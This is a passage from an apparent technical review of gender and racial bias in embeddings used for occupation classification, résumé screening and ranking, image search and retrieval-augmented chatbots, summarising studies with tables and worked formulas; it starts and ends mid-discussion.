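The systems differ more clearly in a counterfactual test. The researchers removed first names from the test biographies, swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", and compared the new predictions with the original ones. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies with word counts, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. With averaged embeddings, about 12,000 people in the test set had a predicted occupation that depended on a few words unrelated to their work. Removing the names may account for some of these changes.

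Most of the errors that disappeared when the gendered words were swapped followed stereotypes. The word-count model classified some female surgeons correctly only when their biographies used male words, and otherwise labelled them professors or physicians. It also misclassified some male paralegals as attorneys and some female rappers as models.

Averaged embeddings probably react more strongly because all words share the same 300 weights. Weights that raise the score of "midwife" also tend to raise the score of "she" if the two words' vectors have something in common, whereas the word-count model can give "she" a small weight of its own. The 12.2% reflects the averaging as well as the embedding, since the neural network starts from the same vectors and changed its predictions least often. The network can put most of its attention weight on a few telling words, as it did with "software" and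 "architect" in a biography of Bill Gates.

Prost and colleagues tested the embedding's contribution more directly on the same biographies. They kept the labels and the type of network the same and changed only the vectors, which they froze during training.

| Vectors | Average TPR gap | Accuracy | Gender recoverable from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 9.1 points | 81.8% | 86% |
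| Gender direction removed from neutral words only | 11.9 points | 80.7% | 88% |
| Gender direction removed from all words, and pairs such as "he" and "she" merged | 6.9 points | 81.7% | 66% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a second classifier that tried to infer gender from the network's internal representation of each biography. The gap was larger when more gender information reached the network. Prost and colleagues describe the embedding as a channel for that information. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in ordinary GloVe their weak, inconsistent gender associations partly mask the pronouns. Removing these associations from the neutral words alone makes the pronouns easier to detect. Even the most thorough change to the vectors left three quarters of the original gap.

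Some researchers use the biographies to compare embeddings without training a classifier. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) compared models of the kind that match candidates to jobs, counting lower similarity between women's and men's biographies in the same occupation as more bias. In one model, average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.60 after knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's output. But when Yadav re-centred the vectors, which should not affect a genuine bias, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. The study did not measure any ranking or decision, so it offers little guidance on which model would treat applicants more equally.

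### Scrubbing and proxies

To test scrubbing as a remedy, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns such as "she" and "his", and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", then retrained all three systems. The gaps narrowed and accuracy stayed roughly the same, but some occupations still had large gaps. The correlation between the gaps and gender balance fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of candidates' shoes can still reveal their gender, so orchestras also put down a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. To measure how much the scrubbed biographies still reveal about gender, the researchers trained new classifiers to predict it from the text. They used 21 occupations with 1,000 women and 1,000 men each, so that the occupation itself provided no clue. The word-count model was right 65.5%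 of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The words that most revealed gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". When the researchers trained the occupation network on scrubbed text, it gave more weight to "women" than when the text included pronouns, so the word had become a proxy for gender. Deleting these five words as well would not solve the problem, because many other words are slightly correlated with gender. It could also remove information relevant to the job, since a physician's biography may mention women because they are her patients. The researchers could not determine whether the remaining differences come from how women and men describe themselves or from their specialties within an occupation.

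The researchers also gave the network trained on scrubbed text some biographies that still had their pronouns. Although "she" had never occurred in its training data, this network paid much more attention to the word than the network that had seen it throughout training. It had learned from the scrubbed text to use "woman" and "mother" as clues, and fastText gives "she" a similar vector, so the pronoun acts as an unusually strong version of the same clue.

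This is the study's clearest sign of an effect that only an embedding can produce, since a word-count model would ignore a word that was missing from its training data. Attention to a word does not necessarily change the prediction, and the researchers did not report how many predictions changed. Still, a company that removes pronouns from its training data and then runs the software on unedited applications may get a system that reacts more to pronouns than one trained on unedited text.

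### Gender in real and generated résumés

In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) studied job applications rather than web biographies. They used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, with self-reported gender. To limit how much occupation could reveal about gender, they paired each man with a woman who had the same type of degree, the same field of study, similar skills and nearly as many years of experience, which left 348,000 résumés. They then removed increasing amounts of gendered information and measured how well a classifier could still recognise gender, using AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect recognition).

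| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words and hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | Averaged word2vec | 0.68 |
| The same | Averaged word2vec, gender direction reduced | 0.67 |
| The same | BigBird, a BERT-like model for long texts | 0.82 |

Averaged static vectors revealed less about gender than word counts did, presumably because averaging obscures rare words that indicate gender. The BERT-like model revealed the most. Some of its clues were easy to understand, such as "scout" and "forklift" for men and "ballet" and "Wellesley", a women's college, for women. Others were ordinary verbs, such as "overhauled" and "inspected" for men and "organized" and "volunteered" for women.

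Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Deleting the most gendered words lowered the gender classifier's AUC to about 0.7 without making these predictions worse, but they had to delete more than 10,000 words. They did not retrain the gender classifier after each deletion, so a new one might have found clues to gender in the remaining words. The study measured how visible gender was and did not test whether the screening model favoured men. They think a screening system becomes unfair only if the hiring data are biased and the model can tell women and men apart.

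Software can also add proxies to a text that had none. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write résumés from 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service, using 40 different names for each profile. The qualifications were identical for all the names. The researchers then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, such as "Berater" for "Beraterin" (a female consultant).

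A simple classifier based on word counts could still predict whether the name had been male or female, with an AUC of 0.90 for résumés by GPT-4o mini, 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B. The main clue was the word used for "specialist". All three models used the neutral "Fachkraft" more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini more often used forms of "Fachmann", and Gemini more often used "Profi". The text held hardly any trace of whether the name had been German or Turkish. Nobody applied for a job with these résumés, and other models may choose words differently. An applicant who asks a chatbot to polish a résumé can avoid these particular clues by leaving out her name. The classifier found these clues without an embedding, so replacing the embedding in a screening tool would not remove them from the text.

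### Synthetic applicants with a known penalty

With real applications, nobody knows exactly how biased the recruiters' decisions were. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* by generating the scores themselves. Their dataset, FairCVdb, contains 24,000 synthetic applicants, each with a biography from *Bias in Bios*, a photograph of a face, and made-up values for education, experience, languages and a few other merits. A formula that doesn't include gender combines these merits with how well the applicant's professional sector suits the job to give a score between 0 and 1. A second set of scores is the same except that the researchers subtracted a penalty from women's scores.

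A network was trained to score applicants from their faces, biographies (as fastText vectors) and merits, once using the fair scores and once using the penalised scores. The test set contained 4,800 applicants, with almost equal numbers of women and men. Men made up 51.9% of the 1,000 highest-scoring applicants after training on the fair scores and 72.9% after training on the penalised scores. With the penalised scores, women's selection rate was only 37% of men's. The applicants, photographs and word vectors were identical in both cases.

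This comparison separates the two causes. The word vectors carried gender information in both versions, but it did harm only when the network was trained on penalised scores. Those scores were the source of the inequality, and the network reproduced it using gender information from the word vectors and the photographs. A separate classifier could predict an applicant's gender from the network's intermediate layer with 65% accuracy when the network had been trained on fair scores, and with almost 90% accuracy when it had been trained on penalised ones.

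Removing gender information from the inputs also worked. Given scrubbed biographies and face data with gender removed, the network trained on penalised scores selected 52.8% men.

### Nine embeddings compared

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used the same synthetic applicants to compare embeddings. They left out the photographs, so a name or pronoun could reach the network only through the text. They trained on the penalised scores because a real employer usually has only past decisions to learn from, and kept the fair scores for checking the results. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) likewise treats the fair scores as the correct ones.

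The nine models are two static embeddings (fastText and GloVe), BERT, RoBERTa, MPNet, two sentence models and two commercial text embeddings from OpenAI. The researchers first trained a network to predict gender from each embedding and the applicant's merits. The network was right 97% to 99.5% of the time with the original biographies, but its accuracy fell to between 74.5% (fastText) and 80.2% (OpenAI's larger model) with scrubbed ones.

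These figures are higher than the 65.5% to 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues found after scrubbing, and part of the difference may come from how the dataset was built. FairCVdb has equal numbers of women and men in each professional sector, but Peña and colleagues do not say whether this holds for each occupation. Nurses, surgeons and physicians form one sector. In the source biographies, about 91% of nurses and 15% of surgeons are women, according to counts by Prost and colleagues (after correcting their two column headings, which are evidently swapped). If the nurses in FairCVdb's synthetic profiles are also mostly women, a network can infer gender from the occupation alone.

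The main test compared each system's top 100 applicants with the top 100 by the fair scores. The published percentages imply that the fair top 100 in the test set had 49 men and 51 women. The researchers counted how many of these 100 also appeared in each system's list. They tested each embedding with original and scrubbed biographies, and with and without adversarial training. As with the clinical notes, adversarial training rewards a network for hiding gender from a second network, but here it changes the scoring network, not the embedding. The table gives the range over the nine embeddings.

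| Biographies | Adversarial training | Qualified men found (of 49) | Qualified women found (of 51) | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 44–48 | 18–24 | 49–63 points |
| Original | Yes | 42–47 | 25–35 | 19–49 points |
| Scrubbed | No | 38–42 | 31–36 | 9–21 points |
| Scrubbed | Yes | 41–45 | 32–38 | 11–25 points |

With the original biographies and no adversarial training, every system found nearly all the qualified men and fewer than half of the qualified women. The published ratio of women to men for GloVe implies a shortlist of 81 men and 19 women. Of these, 33 men and one woman did not belong in the top 100 by the fair scores. An employer who used this list would have treated women unfairly and also lost good candidates.

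Scrubbing left a smaller gap between women and men than adversarial training did for eight of the nine embeddings, all but GloVe. Adding adversarial training to scrubbed text usually helped the system find more of the best applicants, but the gap narrowed for five embeddings and widened for four. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can complement scrubbing but not replace it. Even with both, every system found a smaller share of the qualified women than of the qualified men.

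The choice of embedding mattered less than these two choices, and the data are too limited to rank the nine models. One more woman on the shortlist changes women's recall by two points, so a difference of a few points between BERT and MPNet means little. The researchers also chose each network's settings partly for fairness and allowed a larger loss of accuracy for the original biographies than for the scrubbed ones, so the two kinds of text were not compared on perfectly equal terms.

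How easily gender could be predicted from an embedding was also a poor guide to the result. After scrubbing, gender was easiest to predict from the embeddings of OpenAI's larger model. Yet without adversarial training, that model identified 36 of the 51 qualified women, more than any other model. A richer embedding may carry more information about both an applicant's suitability and her gender.

All the unfairness in this experiment comes from the penalty that Peña and colleagues built into the scores. Nine quite different embeddings all passed it on, and removing names and pronouns blocked much of it. But the experiment cannot measure how much harm an embedding's own stereotypes would do if the recruiters' scores were fair. Real résumés also contain a wider range of proxies than these short biographies, as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys acknowledge, so removing names and pronouns may work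 less well in practice.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Papers on this subject often cite a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Most public knowledge of it comes from a Reuters report by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relies on five anonymous people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people developed software that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its 500 models, which covered different jobs and locations, on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

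By 2015 Amazon had realised that its software's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but according to Dastin's sources the models could still discriminate in other ways. The colleges and verbs are proxies for gender, like those that remained in the biographies after explicit gender indicators were removed.

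Amazon had disbanded the project's team by early 2017, partly because of the software's gender bias and partly because it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The report has no figures on how many women lost an interview because of the tool.

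Nothing in the report indicates that the tool used word embeddings. Dastin writes that the models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés and how much significance to give them. This sounds more like a word-count model, which can learn to penalise "women's" without pretrained vectors, but the description is too brief to be sure. Dastin also doesn't say whether the models were trained to predict earlier hiring decisions or simply resemblance to past applicants. The case is good evidence that a screening tool can learn to prefer men from a company's own records, but it doesn't show what an embedding contributes.

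## Search and ranking by similarity

Amazon's models learned from ten years of applications. An employer without such records can still treat hiring as a search problem, using software that compares the embedding of each résumé with that of the job description and lists the most similar résumés first. The embedding model is used zero-shot, meaning without further training for the task, so its associations directly affect the ranking.

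### How a small difference costs a place

The software first turns every résumé in the database into a text embedding and stores it. When a recruiter enters a job description, called the query, the software turns that into a vector too, computes its cosine with each stored vector, sorts the résumés and shows the first k of them, perhaps ten. If all vectors have length 1, the cosine equals the inner product. Two versions of a résumé that differ only in the name, with vectors r_a and r_b, then differ in score by

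q · (r_a − r_b)

where q is the vector of the job description. The formula for a trained classifier was the same, except that it had the learned weights w in the place of q. Labelled examples can teach a classifier to ignore names. A zero-shot ranking never gets such examples, so a name affects the score whenever it moves the résumé's vector towards or away from the query.

The effect on the score is usually small, but a recruiter sees ranks and not scores. Suppose 1,000 candidates have scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A candidate with score s then has a rank of about

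1 + 1,000 × [1 − Φ((s − 0.60) / 0.05)]

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. A score of 0.72 puts a candidate about 9th, and 0.71 about 15th. If the recruiter looks at ten names, a loss of 0.01 has removed this candidate from view. The same loss in the middle of the list, from 0.60 to 0.59, costs about 79 places and changes nothing, because nobody looks that far down.

The harm to a group depends on how short the list is. In another invented example, two groups have 500 candidates each and the same spread of scores, but the embedding lowers every score in group B by 0.01.

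| Shortlist | From group A | From group B | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 270 | 230 | 0.85 |
| Top 100 | 59 | 41 | 0.70 |
| Top 10 (expected) | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.59 |

The same embedding meets the four-fifths guideline when the shortlist is long and fails it when the shortlist is short, so an auditor has to know how many results recruiters read.

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write résumés for 100 candidates and five jobs. They then added signals of gender, age, residence, language or disability and ranked the résumés with a fine-tuned text embedding. The average score changed by only 0.001 to 0.007, but candidates moved four to five places on average, and between 8% and 16% of the top-ten places went to different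 candidates.

This result passes the audit, which requires at least 80% of the top ten to stay the same, a threshold taken from the four-fifths guideline. But that guideline compares the selection rates of two groups. In the audit, as many candidates entered the top ten as left it under each signal, which implies that all 100 were given the same signal at once. Such a test can show that the ranking is unstable, but it can't show that women lose places to men.

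### Résumés under different names

The best-known test of group differences is Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public collections, covering nine occupations from chief executives to secondary-school teachers. They put a name at the top of each résumé, using 20 first names for each of four groups: black women, black men, white women and white men. The surname was always Williams, which is a weak signal of race because about as many Americans with that name are black as white. Each résumé thus appeared in 80 versions, with different first names but identical qualifications.

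Three text embedding models ranked these versions: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, all built on the language model Mistral-7B. Wilson and Caliskan first used résumés without names to check that the method worked. Résumés from the advertised occupation scored higher than the others, but only by 0.044 on average, so a shift of 0.01 is nearly a quarter of that gap.

For each job description, they selected the top 10% of the résumé versions. They then used a chi-square test to check whether the groups' shares of the selected résumés differed by more than chance would explain. With three models and nine occupations, they ran 27 tests for each comparison.

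| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

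Black men fared worst, and testing for race or gender alone would not have shown how much worse. Male names did better overall, but among both white and black names, more tests favoured women than men. These gender results are hard to reconcile, though part of the discrepancy may arise because each comparison has its own pool of résumés and therefore its own cut-off.

These percentages are shares of tests, but they are easy to misread as selection rates. The study found that black men's names never had a significant advantage over white men's, which is compatible with many of them reaching the top 10%. Even *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a summary for the Brookings Institution, misreports this result, stating that résumés with black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" compared with white men's.

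A statistically significant difference can also be small. The smallest pool, for teachers, yields 160 selected résumés for each of 52 job descriptions. If one test covers all 8,320 selections, as the total of 27 tests suggests, a split of 4,250 to 4,070 would be significant. The test also treats the selections as independent, although many are near-copies of the same résumé. The consistent direction of the race result is therefore better evidence than the significance of any single test.

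The preferences did not follow the make-up of the occupations. Female names had an advantage for engineers, only 15% of whom are women, and for two kinds of sales jobs, but not for human resources, where women are 77% of the workforce. In the classifiers trained on biographies, the gaps closely followed each occupation's gender balance. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the embedding models treat white and male as the default for people, whatever the job.

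The results depended heavily on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text corpus as the black names, which matches the ratio of white to black people in the United States. When the researchers chose white names as frequent as the black ones, the result reversed, with 51.9% of the tests favouring black names and 22.2% favouring white names. The frequencies are approximate because the researchers could not search Mistral's own training data and because some names, such as "Jackson", "Kenya" and "May", are also surnames, places or months.

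This casts doubt on whether the models respond to race itself. They may respond to how common a name is, much as a WEAT score can reflect word frequency. The result is the same for a black applicant with an unusual name, and the main experiment is closer to what a real employer would receive. But under American law, a preference for common names looks more like disparate impact than disparate treatment.

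Wilson and Caliskan also shortened the résumés to a name and a job title. The share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85%, entirely because more of them favoured women. The share of race tests with a significant difference rose only from 94% to 96%, while the share favouring white names fell from 85% to 63%. As in the averaging classifier, the name had more influence in a shorter text, but it did not always favour the same group.

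Removing names would eliminate the effect measured here but, as Wilson and Caliskan point out, would leave other proxies in place.

### Group preference and general instability

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on commercial models in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* and found a more complicated result. They based their experiment on interviews with several companies that use language models in hiring. A text embedding model picks the applicants whose résumés are closest to a job advert, and a language model then summarises those résumés for the recruiter. They tested four embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral on 525 generated and 1,175 public résumés, with 154 job adverts from LinkedIn and 100 first names for each of the same four groups.

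All four models selected the groups unequally in some cases, but they did not favour the same group. In the top 10% chosen by Cohere's model, white women were the largest group 48% of the time and black men 4% of the time. With Mistral's model, white men were the largest group 73% of the time and white women 5%. An employer who switches supplier may therefore change which applicants lose out. The share of tests with significant results averaged 3.7% when the researchers tested each job advert separately and 30.7% when they pooled the adverts for an occupation. They attribute the difference mainly to the test's sensitivity to sample size, which is also a reason to be cautious about the 85.1% in the earlier study.

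Seshadri and colleagues prefer a measure that follows individual résumés, called exclusion:

exclusion = share of the top n résumés that fall out of the top n after a change

When names were changed to signal a different gender or race, an average of 46% of the top five dropped out. Even with a shortlist of 100, every model excluded more than 12%.

These figures don't measure prejudice alone, because exclusion was about as high when the new name belonged to the same group as the old one, for example when one white woman's name replaced another. Replacing line breaks with spaces made Mistral's model drop 73% of its top five, and swapping ten letters also changed the rankings. Any noisy ranking would produce some of this effect. A résumé near the top usually ranks there partly because its wording happened to score well, so a random change is more likely to lower its rank than to raise it. The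 generated résumés were also similar to one another, so many scores were close to the cut-off.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of unequal treatment, because noise alone should affect both directions about equally. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's excluded 63% of the top five résumés, while the reverse change excluded 28%. The other three models favoured women's names, but were more likely to exclude a résumé when a white name was changed to a black one than the reverse. Adding clubs, awards and volunteering that fitted the new identity raised exclusion by a further 16 percentage points for changes from white to black, and by 3 points for changes from black to white.

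The replication confirms that applicants can lose a place because of their name, and it weakens the claim that embedding models all rank groups in the same order. Instability is also a fault, since an applicant who loses an interview because of line breaks has been treated arbitrarily, but it does not by itself disadvantage one group relative to another.

Some résumé search systems learn from past decisions, so the task data matter for them too. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a retriever trained on accepted and rejected applications, 72% of them from men. When the researchers put gender information back into the training résumés, the gender gap in the rankings widened by about 10%, or by about 6% with a training method that used harder examples of unsuitable matches. Only about 15% of the résumés contained this information, because applicants could choose whether to give it.

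The results for embeddings do not carry over to chatbots that read a résumé and answer yes or no. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 such models. Only the oldest kind, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white applicants and men, with a gender gap of 1.9 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, and two newer models showed no gender gap. This pattern is consistent with safety training that pushes a chatbot's answers towards women and minorities. Embedding models produce vectors rather than answers, so such training does not apply to them in the same way.

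### Grammatical gender

In Spanish, French and German, a job title usually reveals the gender of the person who holds it, even on a résumé without a name. A female lawyer in Spain is an "abogada" and a male one an "abogado". García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, entered each job title in both forms and compared the jobs that five multilingual embedding models returned.

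They measured the similarity of two rankings S and T with rank-biased overlap (RBO), in this form:

RBO = (1/k) × sum over d from 1 to k of [number of items that the first d places of S and T share] / d

If two lists of three differ only in that the last two items have changed places, the terms are 1, 1/2 and 1, and the RBO is 0.83. If the first two have changed places, the terms are 0, 1 and 1, and it is 0.67, so disagreement at the top costs more. Identical rankings score 1, and two random orderings of the same long list score about 0.5. (The paper gives 0.5 as the score of a list and its reverse, but for long lists the formula gives about 0.31.)

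The scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 across the models and four languages when the jobs to be ranked were in the masculine form. Two lists this long can score close to 1 and still differ at the top. The Spanish word for "lawyer" had the lowest score of all titles in one of the models. Among the top 20 results for the masculine "abogado", two were for associates or assistants, and the others were legal specialisms. For the feminine "abogada", eight were for associates, assistants or interns. A woman who searched using the feminine title would have seen more junior jobs.

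A stereotype about women's rank at work is one possible cause. Spelling may be another, because Spanish words such as "asistente" have the same form for both genders and so don't conflict with a feminine query as the masculine "abogado" does. The model whose results changed least with gender was also the worst at finding relevant jobs, which might suggest that developers have to give up some accuracy to make results fairer.

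Later results are evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment. TalentCLEF is a yearly competition for systems that match jobs, skills and people. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (2025) reports that the most accurate systems for job titles produced nearly the same rankings for masculine and feminine forms, with a rank-biased overlap (RBO) above 0.97, without explicit correction for bias. One team removed the problem by translating all titles into English first.

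*Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco et al., 2026) describes the next competition, in which systems ranked whole résumés and the organisers switched both names and job titles between masculine and feminine. Average RBO ranged from 0.70 to 0.99, with 0.79 for the organisers' baseline. The most accurate system was also the most stable. It extracted skills and tasks from each résumé before comparing them, which probably removed much of the gendered wording. But the second most accurate system scored only 0.88, so accuracy does not guarantee stability. The organisers warn that a high score shows that a system is robust to these changes, not that it is fair. RBO also does not show which gender benefits, so it would be equally low whether the changes all helped one gender or half helped women and half helped men.

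Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, measured direction as well. They work at Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers, and had language models write 4,019 profiles based on statistics from the company's real ones. For 669 of these, in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch, they made a counterfactual twin that differed only in grammatical signs of gender. In French, for example, "un consultant expérimenté" became "une consultante expérimentée". The queries were 200 project briefs and 200 short searches. The researchers ranked each twin separately against the same unchanged competitors and used three measures:

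- Top-10 overlap takes all the cases in which at least one of the two versions reached the top ten, and gives the share in which both did. If either version reached it in 20 cases and both did in 4, the overlap is 0.20.
- Rank shift is the average number of places between the two versions, in whichever direction.
- Rank-biserial correlation shows the direction. One orders the shifts by size and numbers them from the smallest up. W⁺ is the sum of these numbers for shifts that favour the feminine version, W⁻ is the sum for shifts that favour the masculine one, and the correlation is (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻).

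If the feminine version is ahead by 1 place in one case and behind by 2, 3 and 10 places in three others, W⁺ is 1, W⁻ is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, and the correlation is −0.8. A value of −1 means that every shift favoured the masculine version, and 0 means that the shifts had no consistent direction.

The table shows five of the eleven models, tested on project briefs. Retrieval quality is NDCG for the top ten results, a standard score from 0 to 1 that gives good matches more weight the higher they rank. This score covers all the briefs, while the other columns are for French.

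| Model | Retrieval quality | Top-10 overlap | Rank-biserial correlation | Rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.99 | 525 |
| BGE-m3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | −0.36 | 152 |
| Nomic Embed (v2) | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.82 | 198 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.65 | 0.83 | −0.22 | 106 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.04 | 114 |

With E5 (base), a French freelancer whose profile reached the top ten in one grammatical gender usually missed it in the other, and almost all the shifts favoured men. Most of the 525 places are too far down the ranking for a client to read, so the overlap between the two top tens matters more than the size of the shift. Jouanneau and colleagues link the masculine advantage to earlier evidence that embeddings place feminine job titles further from their English translations than masculine ones. Briefs that use the masculine as the default form could have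 the same effect, since a masculine profile would share more of the query's wording.

Arctic Embed (v2, large) had the best retrieval quality on briefs and hardly any consistent lean toward men or women in the three gendered languages, so on this test nobody would have to choose between quality and equal treatment. Its results were not stable, however. Its overlap was 0.74 in French and only 0.53 in Spanish, so in nearly half the Spanish cases changing the grammatical gender moved the person into or out of the top ten, favoring women about as often as men. The exact overlaps call for some caution, because E5 (small) scored 0.00 in French and German and one of the Arctic models scored 1.00 in Spanish, extremes which suggest that few twins came near the top ten. On short searches most models shifted profiles further, but E5's lean toward men was weaker.

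The rankings barely changed in English and Dutch. Every model had a top-10 overlap of 1.00 and an average shift of less than one place. E5 (base) had a correlation of −0.99 in English even though its shifts averaged 0.41 of a place, because the correlation does not reflect the size of the shifts.

This does not contradict the results of Wilson and Caliskan, because the English twins differed in a few pronouns and not in names. In the TalentCLEF test, where the names changed too, the baseline's RBO for English was only 0.79. Jouanneau and colleagues also criticize the 2024 study for not measuring how good the rankings were, which meant it could not relate bias to quality. Their own data are limited too, since one person checked the twins, the jobs are mostly in technology, and generated profiles are more uniform than real ones.

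### Searching for images

Some models place images and text in the same vector space, so a user can search for images with text or for text with an image. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested how well an intrinsic measure of bias predicts the results of such searches, using two versions of CLIP and another model, BLIP-2.

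For one experiment they took 1,000 images for each of six groups, such as black women or white men, made from photographs of people's faces. They compared every face with the 25 most positive and 25 most negative words in a rated list, using a variant of WEAT for single items:

d = [ average cosine with the positive words − average cosine with the negative words ] / standard deviation of all these cosines

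For each image, they then had the model retrieve the 500 closest of about 20,000 short sentences, such as "This is the word happy", and averaged the human ratings of the words in those sentences. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between this average and the intrinsic measure across the 1,000 images of a group. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the faces in exactly the same order.

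Across 114 such analyses, the correlation averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The total includes 42 baseline analyses, which tested whether positive images retrieve positive words and whether images of a group retrieve that group's name. The four experiments on bias itself had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.91, so including the baselines hardly affects the conclusion.

A strong correlation is less surprising than it seems, because both numbers come from cosines between the same faces and the same kind of words, with no other training or data in between. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not automatic, since it varied between groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for white women but only 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for black men.

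The correlation also compares faces within a group, so it shows which pictures of black women retrieve unpleasant words, not whether black women fare worse than white men. The intrinsic scores compare groups more directly. On a standardised scale, black women averaged −1.43, black men −1.31, white men and women about 0.45, and Asian women 1.21. Together, the results make it likely that a picture search with these models would return more negative words for black faces.

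The larger CLIP model generally had stronger correlations than the smaller one. Ghate and colleagues see a risk that bias propagates more as models grow, but a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence for a trend. They also acknowledge that their experiments do not fully establish cause and effect, because they compared existing models without altering any embedding.

### Retrieval that feeds chatbots

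Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system uses embeddings to find the text closest to the question, and the language model uses that text to write its answer. A skewed ranking can therefore affect people who never see a list of results.

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested how retrieval affects gender bias in a language model's answers. They used 145 questions that have many correct answers, such as who is a famous record-breaking athlete, and defined bias as the share of answers about women minus the share about men. Without retrieval, the smallest Llama model scored −0.52, or about three men for every woman. The embedding scored −0.25, based on the document it ranked first for each question. The two together scored −0.62. With a larger Llama model, adding retrieval reduced the bias from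 −0.61 to −0.56, so the bias of the combined system is not simply the sum of the biases of its parts.

The researchers then fine-tuned the embedding to prefer documents about women to varying degrees. They connected 20 of the resulting versions to each of six language models and kept the documents the same. The results followed a straight line:

R = s × E + L + ε

Here R is the bias of the whole system, E is the bias of the embedding, L is the bias of the language model alone, and ε covers other influences, such as irrelevant documents. The slope s measures how strongly the language model's output depends on its input. Because only the embedding changed, this is direct evidence that an embedding can skew a chatbot's answers. The correlations for image search could not provide such evidence.

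The line also implies that a neutral embedding does not produce neutral answers. If L is −0.5, s is 0.8 and ε is zero, E must be about +0.6 for men and women to appear equally often. Kim and colleagues found that the version of the embedding that gave the most balanced answers usually favoured women. An embedding with 109 million parameters could offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion. The slope was steeper for questions about gender than for questions about political opinions.

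The harm here is representational, and the standard is an equal split between men and women, although for some of these questions there are more famous men in history. The experiments also gave the language model only one document per question, whereas most real systems supply several. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends the approach to several documents by modelling how a document's influence on the answer depends on its position in the list.

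## Pronoun resolution and translation

A chatbot that retrieves an article still has to work out who did what in it. Part of that job is coreference resolution, which means finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Pronouns are often the hard part, as in two invented sentences that differ by one word:

- The engineer phoned the nurse because he felt ill.
- The engineer phoned the nurse because she felt ill.

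The pronoun most likely refers to the engineer in both sentences, because people who feel ill phone nurses. Its gender doesn't show which person is meant, since either could be a man or a woman.

In the late 2010s, the leading neural systems gave a score to each pairing of a pronoun with an earlier expression, and linked the pronoun to the best-scoring expression or to none. The word vectors of both expressions went into the score, so a system could learn to treat similar vectors as a sign that two expressions belong together. This works well for "she" and "the queen". For occupations, it brings in the stereotype. A much simplified scorer might be

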